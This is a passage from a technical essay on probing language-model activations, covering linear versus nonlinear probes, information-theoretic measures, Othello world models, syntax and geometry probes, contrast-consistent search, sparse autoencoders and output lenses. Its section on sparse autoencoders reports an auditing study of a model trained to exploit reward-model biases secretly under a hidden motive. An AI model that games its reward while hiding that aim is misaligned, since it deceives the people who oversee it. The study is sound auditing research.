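Getting three out of four points right overstates how well the linear probe separates the classes. Without its constant term, which doesn't affect the ranking, the probe gives the positive points scores of s and −s and the negative points scores of t and −t. For every positive-negative pair it ranks correctly, it ranks the pair with both signs flipped incorrectly, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the four points sets both weights to zero, so its predictions are no better than chance. When Lee and Kondor embedded the same problem in 64 coordinates, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe had 1.000.

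If linear probes can decode from a language model's activations whether a text has positive sentiment and whether it mentions France, a quadratic probe can tell whether exactly one of these is true. Few people would conclude that the model represents this combination. Ten linearly decodable properties form 45 such pairs, so a nonlinear probe can succeed on many properties that the model never computes.

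Lee and Kondor's experiment on subject-verb agreement shows how much a probe can compute itself. They trained 30 linear probes for properties of words on three Pythia models, applied them to a subject and a verb, and used the 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, depending on the model, and a probe with a single product reached 0.901 to 0.955. A full quadratic probe reached only 0.819 to 0.872 despite scoring at least 0.995 on its training data, a sign of overfitting.

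The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences. Lee and Kondor did this to prevent shortcuts, but it also means that the model never processed the two words together, so it cannot have computed whether they agreed. The probe made that comparison using the information about each word in the activations.

### How powerful should a probe be?

Examples like this suggest keeping probes simple. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, argues for the opposite. It defines the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property T and the activations R,

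I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly. However, a probe's expected log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, can never be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound.

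Processing cannot add information, so the input holds at least as much information about the property as any layer does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations hold as much information about the property as the input. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, this makes searching for syntax in BERT "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

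The mathematics is sound, but I(T; R) does not measure what most people want to learn from a probe. In the exclusive-or example, the two coordinates hold one bit about the label both before and after a layer multiplies them. Mutual information therefore does not reveal the multiplication, which is the computation a researcher would hope to detect.

The argument also assumes a perfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages and compared the result with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. BERT's activations also identify the word, so their true mutual information with parts of speech cannot be lower than fastText's. The estimates could be lower because the probes had not learned everything from the available data. The researchers acknowledge that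 BERT may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve from the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. In the exclusive-or example, the best linear probe guesses, at a cost of one bit per label, so V-information is zero. For quadratic probes it is one bit. If a later layer stores the product x₁x₂ in a coordinate of its own, linear V-information rises from zero to one bit, while mutual information stays at one throughout. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds nothing in the classical sense but makes the content usable.

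V-information still assumes unlimited training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier theory to account for limited data. Its measure compares two predictors after N training examples, one with access to the activations and one without. Under this measure, processing the activations can make them more useful for prediction, and access to them can even make predictions worse. With very few examples, a probe on BERT's activations overfitted and predicted worse than one that ignored them. With unlimited data and a probe family that can express the true relationship, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

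Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the length of a message. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. With a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, but the receiver also needs the probe, so

description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(label | activation)

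In an "online" version, the sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch, so the probe itself doesn't need to be sent. The message is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples.

Description length can distinguish between cases when accuracy is misleading. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's lowest layer, which contains fixed word vectors. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on a control task that gave each word a random tag. The description lengths were 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 kilobits for the random ones. The method used to measure description length also prunes units the probe does not need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

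That comparison partly reflects the labels, since random tags have no pattern to compress. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one on the same labels avoids this problem. For parts of speech in ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights above the word vectors. The description length was 209 kilobits with trained weights and 273 with random ones, about 30% more.

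In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) treat a probe's accuracy and complexity as separate measures. They train many probes and keep each one that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the result. If only accuracy counted, the argument that the input is at least as good as any layer would apply again. Maximising simplicity alone would favour a vector that merely identifies the word, because a very simple probe can do little more than look up each word's usual tag.

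Even the full frontier gave odd results for parts of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word-identity vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. BERT did better on a harder task, reconstructing a sentence's whole grammatical tree, but not in every language. Its area under the frontier was 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText, and 0.25 in Marathi, against 0.27.

None of these measures gives a single true amount of information, because each depends on a choice of probe family, code or complexity scale. That dependence seems acceptable in a measure that can distinguish a computed answer from the information needed to compute it. Linear probes are a sensible default for that purpose, but the model can use information they miss, since the MLP in every transformer layer could compute an exclusive-or that no linear probe can read.

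### The Othello case

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear probes comes from a study of Othello, a board game in which Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal next moves, giving it only the earlier moves in each game. They then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

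Nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations better than linear ones did. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different board, they could in some situations control which moves the model produced. This was evidence that the model had learned the state of the board and used it. The better results from nonlinear probes suggested that it stored the board in a nonlinear form.

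A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues kept the probe linear but changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", as seen by the player at each move. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the probe's accuracy layer by layer, rising from 90.8% to 99.5%.

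The two sets of labels are related by an exclusive-or. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is "mine" when m = c·t is 1, so c = m·t. If the activations encode m and t along separate directions, a linear probe cannot recover the disc's colour from a mixture of Black's and White's turns, but a nonlinear probe can, by multiplying m and t. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should recover the colours too.

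Li and colleagues were right that the board could be read from the activations. They needed a nonlinear probe because they labelled the discs by colour, whereas the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues also steered the model by adding and subtracting vectors, which is stronger evidence than probe accuracy that labels relative to the player match something the model uses. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the board representation is unlikely to be a quirk of one small network.

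Researchers had to know the game to think of the labels "mine" and "yours", even though they look obvious in hindsight. No general method exists for finding the right labels for a property such as honesty, so if nobody has found a linear version of a concept yet, that is weak evidence that the model encodes it nonlinearly.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The size of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes depends on both the network and the probes' training data. For image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained probes on pictures showing some of the possible combinations of attributes. When training covered 93% of the combinations, a linear probe on DINO ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 0.80 and a nonlinear one reached 0.92. On a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels, the accuracies were 0.79 and 0.82. When training covered only 25%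 of the combinations, the nonlinear probe on this second network did worse than the linear one, at 0.55 against 0.59.

A more accurate probe need not change the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but showed the same differences between models and layers. Li and Subramani found that, for inflection and dictionary form, multilayer probes were about as selective as linear ones or less selective in most languages. Turkish was an exception, with multilayer probes more selective in several families of models.

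Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether detecting false answers requires a nonlinear probe. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested probes on matched true and false texts, using three models and three datasets. Regularised logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. Projecting the activations onto the mean difference gave only 0.834, but Fisher's discriminant with a stabilised covariance estimate, also a linear probe, reached 0.920. Most of the signal that the projection missed was therefore linear, and what looked like complex structure came mostly from the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix.

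Bhandari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They had each model answer trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to the answer, and trained probes to tell whether the appended word was right. The multilayer probe beat the best linear probe on all three models, with AUROCs of 0.759 against 0.711, 0.687 against 0.610 and 0.732 against 0.632. It also did best in five of six tests on other datasets, but in the sixth it scored 0.573 and the mean difference scored 0.672.

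A shortage of data explains only part of this gap. Bhandari and colleagues first fitted the linear probe to 20,000 examples on two of the models. When they used the full set of about 1.2 million, the gap shrank by 41% on one model and 25% on the other. Stabilising the covariance, as Lee, Seo and Lim had done, then changed the AUROC by at most 0.010.

The label is a more serious problem because it is an exclusive-or. The appended word is right if the answer is correct and the word is "True", or if the answer is wrong and the word is "False". A model could encode correctness and the appended word along two separate directions, and a multilayer probe would still beat a linear one by combining them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may be doing this. But if the activations held only those two features, the linear probes should have had AUROCs close to 0.5. Their AUROCs were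 0.610 to 0.711, which suggests that the models had partly computed for themselves whether the word was right.

### Finding the cause of a gap

After a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, four explanations remain open, and each has its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the property nonlinearly | Find the simplest nonlinear formula that matches the probe, then change the activations as it prescribes | The formula holds on new data, and the model's output changes as predicted |
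| The labels are unsuitable | Relabel the property relative to something else the model may track, or fit separate linear probes for each value of that variable | Linear probes catch up |
| A probe had too little data | Refit both probes on increasing amounts of data | The gap shrinks steadily |
| The probe computes the answer | Give a nonlinear probe only the scores of linear probes for simpler properties, or run it on an untrained copy of the network | It does about as well as before |

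These explanations can overlap. In the Othello case, the labels were unsuitable, and the nonlinear probe compensated by computing the product. The data test is the easiest to run, but its result can be ambiguous because more data helps both an overfitted nonlinear probe and a poorly estimated linear one. If the label is a pure exclusive-or, a linear probe will fail however much data it is trained on.

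The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the model encodes the property nonlinearly and that the probe computes it from simpler properties. Suppose a property is present when the activation's projection onto some direction is close to zero, and absent when it is far from zero on either side. A linear probe fails, but a nonlinear probe can read the property from the square of the projection. Nothing simpler has to be combined, so a nonlinear encoding is the better explanation. A single weighted sum can also fail to read circular features, such as the days of the week in some models. But when linear probes can read the simpler properties, decoding alone can't show whether the model ever combines them, and finding out requires intervening on the model.

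A first step for the trivia experiment would be to train one linear probe on the answers followed by "True" and another on those followed by "False". If the two together matched the multilayer probe, the exclusive-or in the labels would explain its advantage. If they still did worse with the full data, a nonlinear encoding of correctness would become more plausible.

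## Can a probe show the geometry of a representation?

Researchers use geometric probes to look for shapes in a model's activations, such as a circle of weekdays, a layout of cities that matches a map, or distances between words that match their distances in a grammatical tree. Because the researcher usually chooses the shape in advance, a good fit shows only that the activations are compatible with it. Other shapes may fit just as well, so most of the work is ruling them out.

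### Distances in a grammatical tree

Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "dogs chase cats", the verb has a link to each noun, so each noun is one link from "chase" and two links from the other noun. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that recovers these distances from the activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two words:

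predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in each sentence. The probe uses the same B for every sentence.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, with "dogs" at (1, 0, 5), "chase" at (0, 0, −2) and "cats" at (0, 1, 3). The raw squared distances are 50 for dogs–chase, 26 for chase–cats and 6 for dogs–cats. Joining the words by the shortest links would wrongly connect the two nouns. If B drops the third coordinate, the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, which gives the correct tree.

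Squaring the distance makes it possible to represent a tree exactly. If every link in the tree is one unit long and has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't do this for a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be one unit from the verb and two units from the other dependents, so every pair would have to be on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible with three points. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

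They scored the probe by the share of links it recovered and by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the word vectors | Links recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: join each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

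The fairest comparison is between the two ELMo rows, because the untrained layer has the same capacity as the trained one. Training added about 17 percentage points. BERT-large has 1,024 coordinates, but allowing B more than 64 or 128 output dimensions brought no further gain, so the probe needed only a small part of the activation.

Distances do not show which of two linked words governs the other. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, B, so that ‖Bh‖² matched a word's depth in the tree. On the same BERT layer, this probe identified the top word of the sentence 90.1% of the time. The polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) keeps the distances and adds angles to represent the type and direction of each link.

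### Does the probe find grammar or meaning?

A probe could link "dogs" to "chase" only because dogs often chase things. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) checked for this by training probes on ordinary English and testing them on sentences with many of the real words replaced by invented ones. The grammar stayed the same, but every probe did worse. On the structural probe, BERT's lead in rank correlation over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell slightly below the trivial method of joining each word to the next. A second probe, trained to identify the links between words, recovered on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of them, though BERT still beat its strongest baseline by 20.4 points.

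Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack grammar, since the probes, trained only on normal text, could be at fault. Invented words also give the model unfamiliar spellings to process. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* by replacing words in five languages with other real words that occur in the same grammatical context. They used a related probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link. With the replacement words, the share of English words that the probe attached to the right governing word fell from 74.2% to 70.4% for a multilingual BERT. The largest drop, for a multilingual GPT on Arabic, was from 59.5% to 46.9%. Meaning helps these probes, but they keep most of their accuracy without it.

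Word order is a more serious confound. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that structural probes tend to link words close together in the sentence. Putting adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered the probe's accuracy at linking the two by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once they were three positions apart. For very deeply nested words, the probe did no better than the untransformed activations.

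The score also depends on what the probe optimises. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a parser with the same parameters as the structural probe but a different training objective recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English. The structural probe ranked distances better. A figure such as 81.7% therefore depends on the model, the probe's form and its training objective.

### Maps and timelines

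Regression probes predict numbers instead of classes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through the Llama-2 models and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of each name. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe had an R² of 0.911 on unseen places and a nonlinear probe had 0.926, so the coordinates are almost entirely linearly decodable. For places within New York City, the linear probe's R² was only 0.359.

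A map drawn from these predictions looks like a world atlas, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only represent which country each place is in. If the activations had a separate direction for each country, the probe could weight France's direction by France's latitude, Kenya's by Kenya's latitude, and so on. It would then put every place at the centre of its country, and the geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

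They therefore removed whole countries from the probe's training data and tested the probe on those countries. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from training. The probe tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. A pure country code would give no information about where a missing country lies, so this result is evidence for something more map-like. Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak because a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

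The evidence for a timeline is better. Leaving a whole century of historical figures out of the probe's training data raised its error in predicting the year of death only from 0.115 to 0.119.

### Circles and helices

For the days of the week, a straight line is the wrong shape, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A circle fits better. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day k at

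(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

One linear probe can read the first coordinate and another the second, and together they give the angle, which identifies the day. The first coordinate alone doesn't identify every day, because it is 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Projecting the circle onto some other line can separate all seven days, but the scores rise around one half of the circle and fall around the other, so they don't follow the order of the week. A single linear probe can still pick out Monday with a cut-off of 0.8 on the first coordinate, so "Is it Monday?" is linearly decodable even though no single direction represents the day of the week.

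In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a criterion for when a feature needs two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. A circle does not split this way, because x² + y² = 1 at every point, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

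Numbers have no natural endpoint, but their digits repeat. In three mid-sized models, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that a generalised helix describes the activations for numbers. It combines a straight line, along which the number a grows, with circles on which it has the coordinates

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for several periods T, which *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 27 and 37 share a position because they end in the same digit, while the straight part tells them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining rotations, like the hand of a clock. This is possible because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so the coordinates of two numbers determine those of their sum. They supported the proposal with interventions as well as the fit.

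### Many shapes can fit the same activations

An attempt to fit a circle to the seven weekdays will almost always succeed. A linear transformation plus a constant can send nearly any seven average activations to any seven points, just as a linear probe can fit any labels on a few examples with 4,096 coordinates. The transformation could arrange the days in a circle, on a straight line or in alphabetical order, all without error. Testing on new sentences would not expose the problem, because new activations for "Monday" would mostly be close to the old ones, and the probe would therefore place them close to the point it had assigned to Monday.

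The same difficulty affects Gurnee and Tegmark's map. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) reproduced their result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained linear probes on the same landmarks to predict positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error was 535 miles, measured through the Earth. Eastern Siberia and Alaska are side by side on a globe but at opposite edges of a flat map, and neither set of coordinates is a linear function of the other. Since linear probes can read both, the activations must contain more than either shape alone, and "the model has a map" and "the model has a globe" are equally poor summaries. Activations that encoded only each landmark's country would be enough for probes to recover a rough version of both.

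Fitting different shapes to the same data is the most direct way to find out how much the choice of shape matters. Predicting whole regions left out of the fit is usually a harder test of a shape than predicting randomly chosen examples. For weekdays, this would mean fitting the circle to six days and predicting where the seventh falls.

Another check is to use a method that doesn't impose a shape on the data. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using calendar order. Engels and colleagues found their circles this way, after an automatic method had picked out groups of related directions, so the circular order did not come from the fitting. It may still come from simple patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives circles from how often words occur together. If how often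 two months appear together depends only on the number of months between them, the main components of the table of frequencies are sines and cosines, and plotting the first pair gives a circle. A model could learn this circle from its training data without ever using it in a calculation.

Word statistics are therefore a good baseline for geometry too. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed a mean-difference vector for each of 201 mathematical concepts and compared the vectors for structures such as groups and rings with a graph of which structures are special cases of others. The vectors reflected how close two structures were in the graph, but word statistics from the same texts did so equally well or better. After Gangloff removed what the word statistics explained, none of this relationship remained. The vectors also did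 not show which of two structures was a special case of the other, although a separate probe on the activations could tell whether an object was an instance of a structure.

### Do the points between weekdays mean anything?

Calling a set of activations a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface, implies that the points between the observed ones also belong to it. Researchers can test this by moving activations along the shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays and other ordered concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along these curves approximately matched distances between the model's output distributions, which suggested that the weekdays form a continuous ring.

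*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the result depends on the layer. Moving the activation around the ring at layer 28 of 32 changed the output smoothly. At layer 2, before most of the model's processing, the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Sensitivity to small changes in the activation had seven minima, one at each weekday.

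They also tested whether the gaps might represent time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that words such as "early" and "late" shift a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction, outside the plane of the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

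Activations did not fall in the gaps when the day was uncertain either. When a sentence left it unclear whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation stayed on one day's side and moved towards the centre of the ring. In web text, weekday activations formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted a shift that the surrounding text caused in all seven days together. Subtracting it reduced the typical scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, so most of the apparent spread into the gaps came from this shift.

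Gupta and colleagues do not extend the result to every circle or curve, and I wouldn't either. Low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that a model normally produces an activation, and part of the step pattern arises because the seven days have separate output tokens.

Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, whereas temperature is continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly when researchers move activations along shapes fitted to concepts such as temperature and colour. But even for continuous quantities, a smooth curve can miss the activations that the model produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations that vary with the mean and spread of a distribution, and found that points interpolated between known activations did not match the average activations measured for the corresponding distributions.

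## Does a reading made without concept labels show more?

The weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found is more convincing because they found it without using weekday labels. But a concept found without labels may still not be the model's own, even though no researcher suggested it. A method without labels still has to optimise something, and its designers have to assume that whatever scores best is a concept. They may assume that truth is consistent, that models combine only a few features at a time, that concepts line up with words the model can output, or that a text describes an activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it. These assumptions are reasonable, but each fails in known ways.

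### Truth from consistency

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for what a model knows to be true without telling the probe which answers are correct. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so that exactly one of them is true. They centred the activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, to stop the probe from simply detecting the answer word. A linear probe then gave the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimised the average over all pairs of

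(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes this term zero, so the second term, for confidence, rewards probes that give one of the two texts a probability close to zero. The loss doesn't use correct answers. But swapping true and false leaves the loss of a consistent probe unchanged, so someone still has to find out which end of the direction means "true".

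In the original experiments, which covered six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. This raised the hope that activations could reveal the truth even when a model's output does not.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss doesn't single out truth, because a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach a loss of zero. For example, let f be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a consistency term of (f − f)² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because either f or 1 − f is zero.

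The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can do the same job in a real model. To track animals, the probe has to give high scores to "yes" texts about animals and "no" texts about anything else. This is an exclusive-or, so a linear probe can read it only if the activations already encode the combination. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that real activations often do encode such combinations. When they inserted one of two irrelevant words at random, or stated a fictional character's opinion, the resulting classifiers predicted the distracting feature instead of the correct answer. They conclude that existing unsupervised methods seem to discover "whatever feature of the activations is most prominent".

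A low CCS loss is therefore evidence that some property of the questions is prominent, but it doesn't show which one. Researchers can check by comparing the probe's output with known answers, but if they have those answers, they could use ordinary logistic regression instead. The method would be most valuable for questions that nobody can answer, where this check is impossible. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have a similar problem distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, since a character's beliefs can be just as consistent.

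### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to copy activations through a very wide middle layer, in which only a few units, called latents, are active at once. For an activation h it computes

z = r(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where r again replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the values of the latents and ĥ is the copy. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c to minimise

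‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The second term penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. Either way, the SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions (columns of D). The assumption is that the model also composes each activation from a few of many possible features.

Before r is applied, a latent's value has the same formula as a linear probe's score. In the version with the sparsity penalty, a latent and a linear probe with the same weights classify every text identically at any cut-off above zero. In the top-k version, whether a latent is active also depends on how strong the other latents are.

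An SAE learns its weights without labels, but its latents have no names until a person or a language model examines the texts on which each is most active and proposes one. A researcher with labelled examples can also pick the latent that best separates them, but in a large dictionary some latent will fit by chance. If an SAE had 16,384 latents, each active on a random half of the examples, on average one of them would perfectly match labels assigned to 14 examples by coin flip. Real latents are active much less often, which makes accidental matches rarer, but the researcher still has to confirm the choice on new examples.

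Choosing from existing SAE latents could still work better than fitting thousands of weights when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on SAE latents sometimes did better than ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

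SAEs also did poorly in a more practical comparison. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained this version on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and had taught it to exploit those biases secretly. Access to an SAE did not reliably help the agent discover the motive. Some latents responded to individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none represented reward-model bias itself.

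In earlier work on the same model, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them. So the concepts in an SAE's dictionary depend on its training data as well as on the model.

The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, both have strength 1 in a text, and all columns of D have length 1. Representing the text with two latents, one for each concept, would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal between them would reconstruct the activation equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two concepts nearly always occur together, training favours the merged latent, even if later layers use the concepts separately.

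Still, an SAE latent that tracks a concept on new data gives evidence that a linear probe doesn't. A linear probe can pick up a faint signal because it is trained on labels for the concept, whereas training rewards an SAE for representing a feature only if that improves the reconstruction. The missing latent for reward-model bias is much weaker evidence, since the auditing agent's other tools showed that the model did have the concept.

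### Reading through the output layer

Lenses use the model's own vocabulary instead of concept labels. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, passes an activation from an intermediate layer directly to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. Two later lenses apply a correction to the activation first.

| Lens | Formula | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | softmax(W·norm(h)) | No correction |
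| Tuned | softmax(W·norm(Ah + b)) | Training A and b at each layer to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian | softmax(W·norm(Jh)) | The model's own derivatives, averaged over many texts |

Here norm is the rescaling step before the output layer, and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score before the softmax is the dot product of its row and the rescaled activation. The logit lens is therefore tens of thousands of linear probes whose weights nobody fitted for probing. If "Paris" has the highest score at layer 20, the model would probably have output "Paris" had it stopped there. But the score only measures how well the activation aligns with the "Paris" row, so it doesn't show that later layers use the part of the activation that matches that row, or even leave it in place.

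We learn even less when the logit lens finds nothing, because the model may hold the information in a form the lens can't read. Suppose a model stores the answer "Paris" along one direction at layer 5, and later layers copy it to the direction that the output layer reads. If the two directions are at right angles, the lens won't detect "Paris" at layer 5, although a linear probe could read it perfectly. Some properties, such as the length of a line of text, have no obvious token for the lens to show. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, it produces very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. GPT-Neo evidently holds information about the next token in those earlier layers, but not in the format its output layer reads.

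In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the logit lens as "often brittle" and add a learned correction at each layer. According to the documentation of their software, *Tuned Lens*, a model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from one layer to the next. They freeze the model and adjust the correction's parameters, A and b, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

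This makes the tuned lens a trained linear probe whose labels are the model's own predictions. Like other probes, it can succeed for misleading reasons. For example, if an early activation reveals only that the text is a French recipe, the lens can learn which words usually come next in French recipes, before the model has computed its own prediction. Training also doesn't reward the lens for showing an idea that the model represents at an intermediate layer but doesn't express in its next token.

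In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed the Jacobian lens to find such unspoken ideas. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t alters the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. They averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

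J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Applying the output layer to J(ℓ)h gives the words that the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average over many contexts. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output a word from how the model uses the activation in one particular text.

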